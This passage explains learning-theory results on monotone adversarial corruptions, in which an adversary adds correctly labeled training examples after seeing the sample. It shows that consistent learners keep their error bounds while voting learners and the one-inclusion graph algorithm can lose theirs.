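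A less obvious weakness appears when the training examples are not drawn independently. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an adversary who sees n independently drawn examples and then chooses more to add. Every added example is correctly labeled, and the learner receives all the examples in random order. Its error is still measured on the original distribution. People who select extra training examples after a first look at their data create the same kind of dependence, though without intending harm.

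Any consistent learner keeps its guarantee however many correctly labeled examples an adversary adds. A hypothesis that fits the enlarged data also fits the n original examples, and the error bound of order d·log(n/d)/n holds uniformly over all hypotheses that fit those n examples.

Voting learners can lose their advantage when an adversary can add examples to the training data. Let the class again consist of hypotheses that mark ten of 1,000 equally likely points, plus the target, which marks none. For each group of ten points, add to the domain one special point of probability zero, which every hypothesis labels negative. If a special point appears in the training data and none of the points in its group do, the consistent learner marks that group. Otherwise, when all labels are negative, it marks nothing. After 3,912 ordinary examples, about 20 points are still unseen, so the adversary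 can pick ten of them and add six copies of that group's special point. With probability 99.6%, at least two of the three blocks receive a copy. At least two of the three hypotheses then mark the same ten points, and the vote has error 0.01, the same as the worst single hypothesis trained on all the data.

In general, Larsen and colleagues show that adding 2n/t examples is enough to force an error of order d·log(n/d)/n on a vote whose members each train on at least t examples. For Hanneke's learner, bagging and the vote of three, t is proportional to n, so a constant number is enough. The learner in this example is contrived, but a variant of the construction works against voters that choose a consistent hypothesis uniformly at random.

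The one-inclusion graph algorithm can do much worse. Suppose each hypothesis marks one of 2n equally likely numbers and its twin, which has probability zero, and the target again marks none. After seeing the sample, the adversary adds the twin of every number in it. No pattern can now differ from the empty one at a seen number alone, so the empty pattern's only remaining edge is the one for the new point. Pointing this edge either way satisfies the limit. If the algorithm chooses at random among the best sets of directions, it is wrong on half of the unseen numbers, and its expected error is at least 1/4 for every large n.

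If the adversary must choose its examples before seeing the sample, the original examples remain independent and the algorithm keeps its expected error of d/(n + 1). If the adversary sees the sample first, no known learner improves on d·log(n/d)/n for every class. Larsen and colleagues could not prove that a better learner is impossible, and in each of their hard cases a vote over all hypotheses in the class makes no mistakes. Whether a better learner exists is open even when the adversary adds only a constant number of examples.
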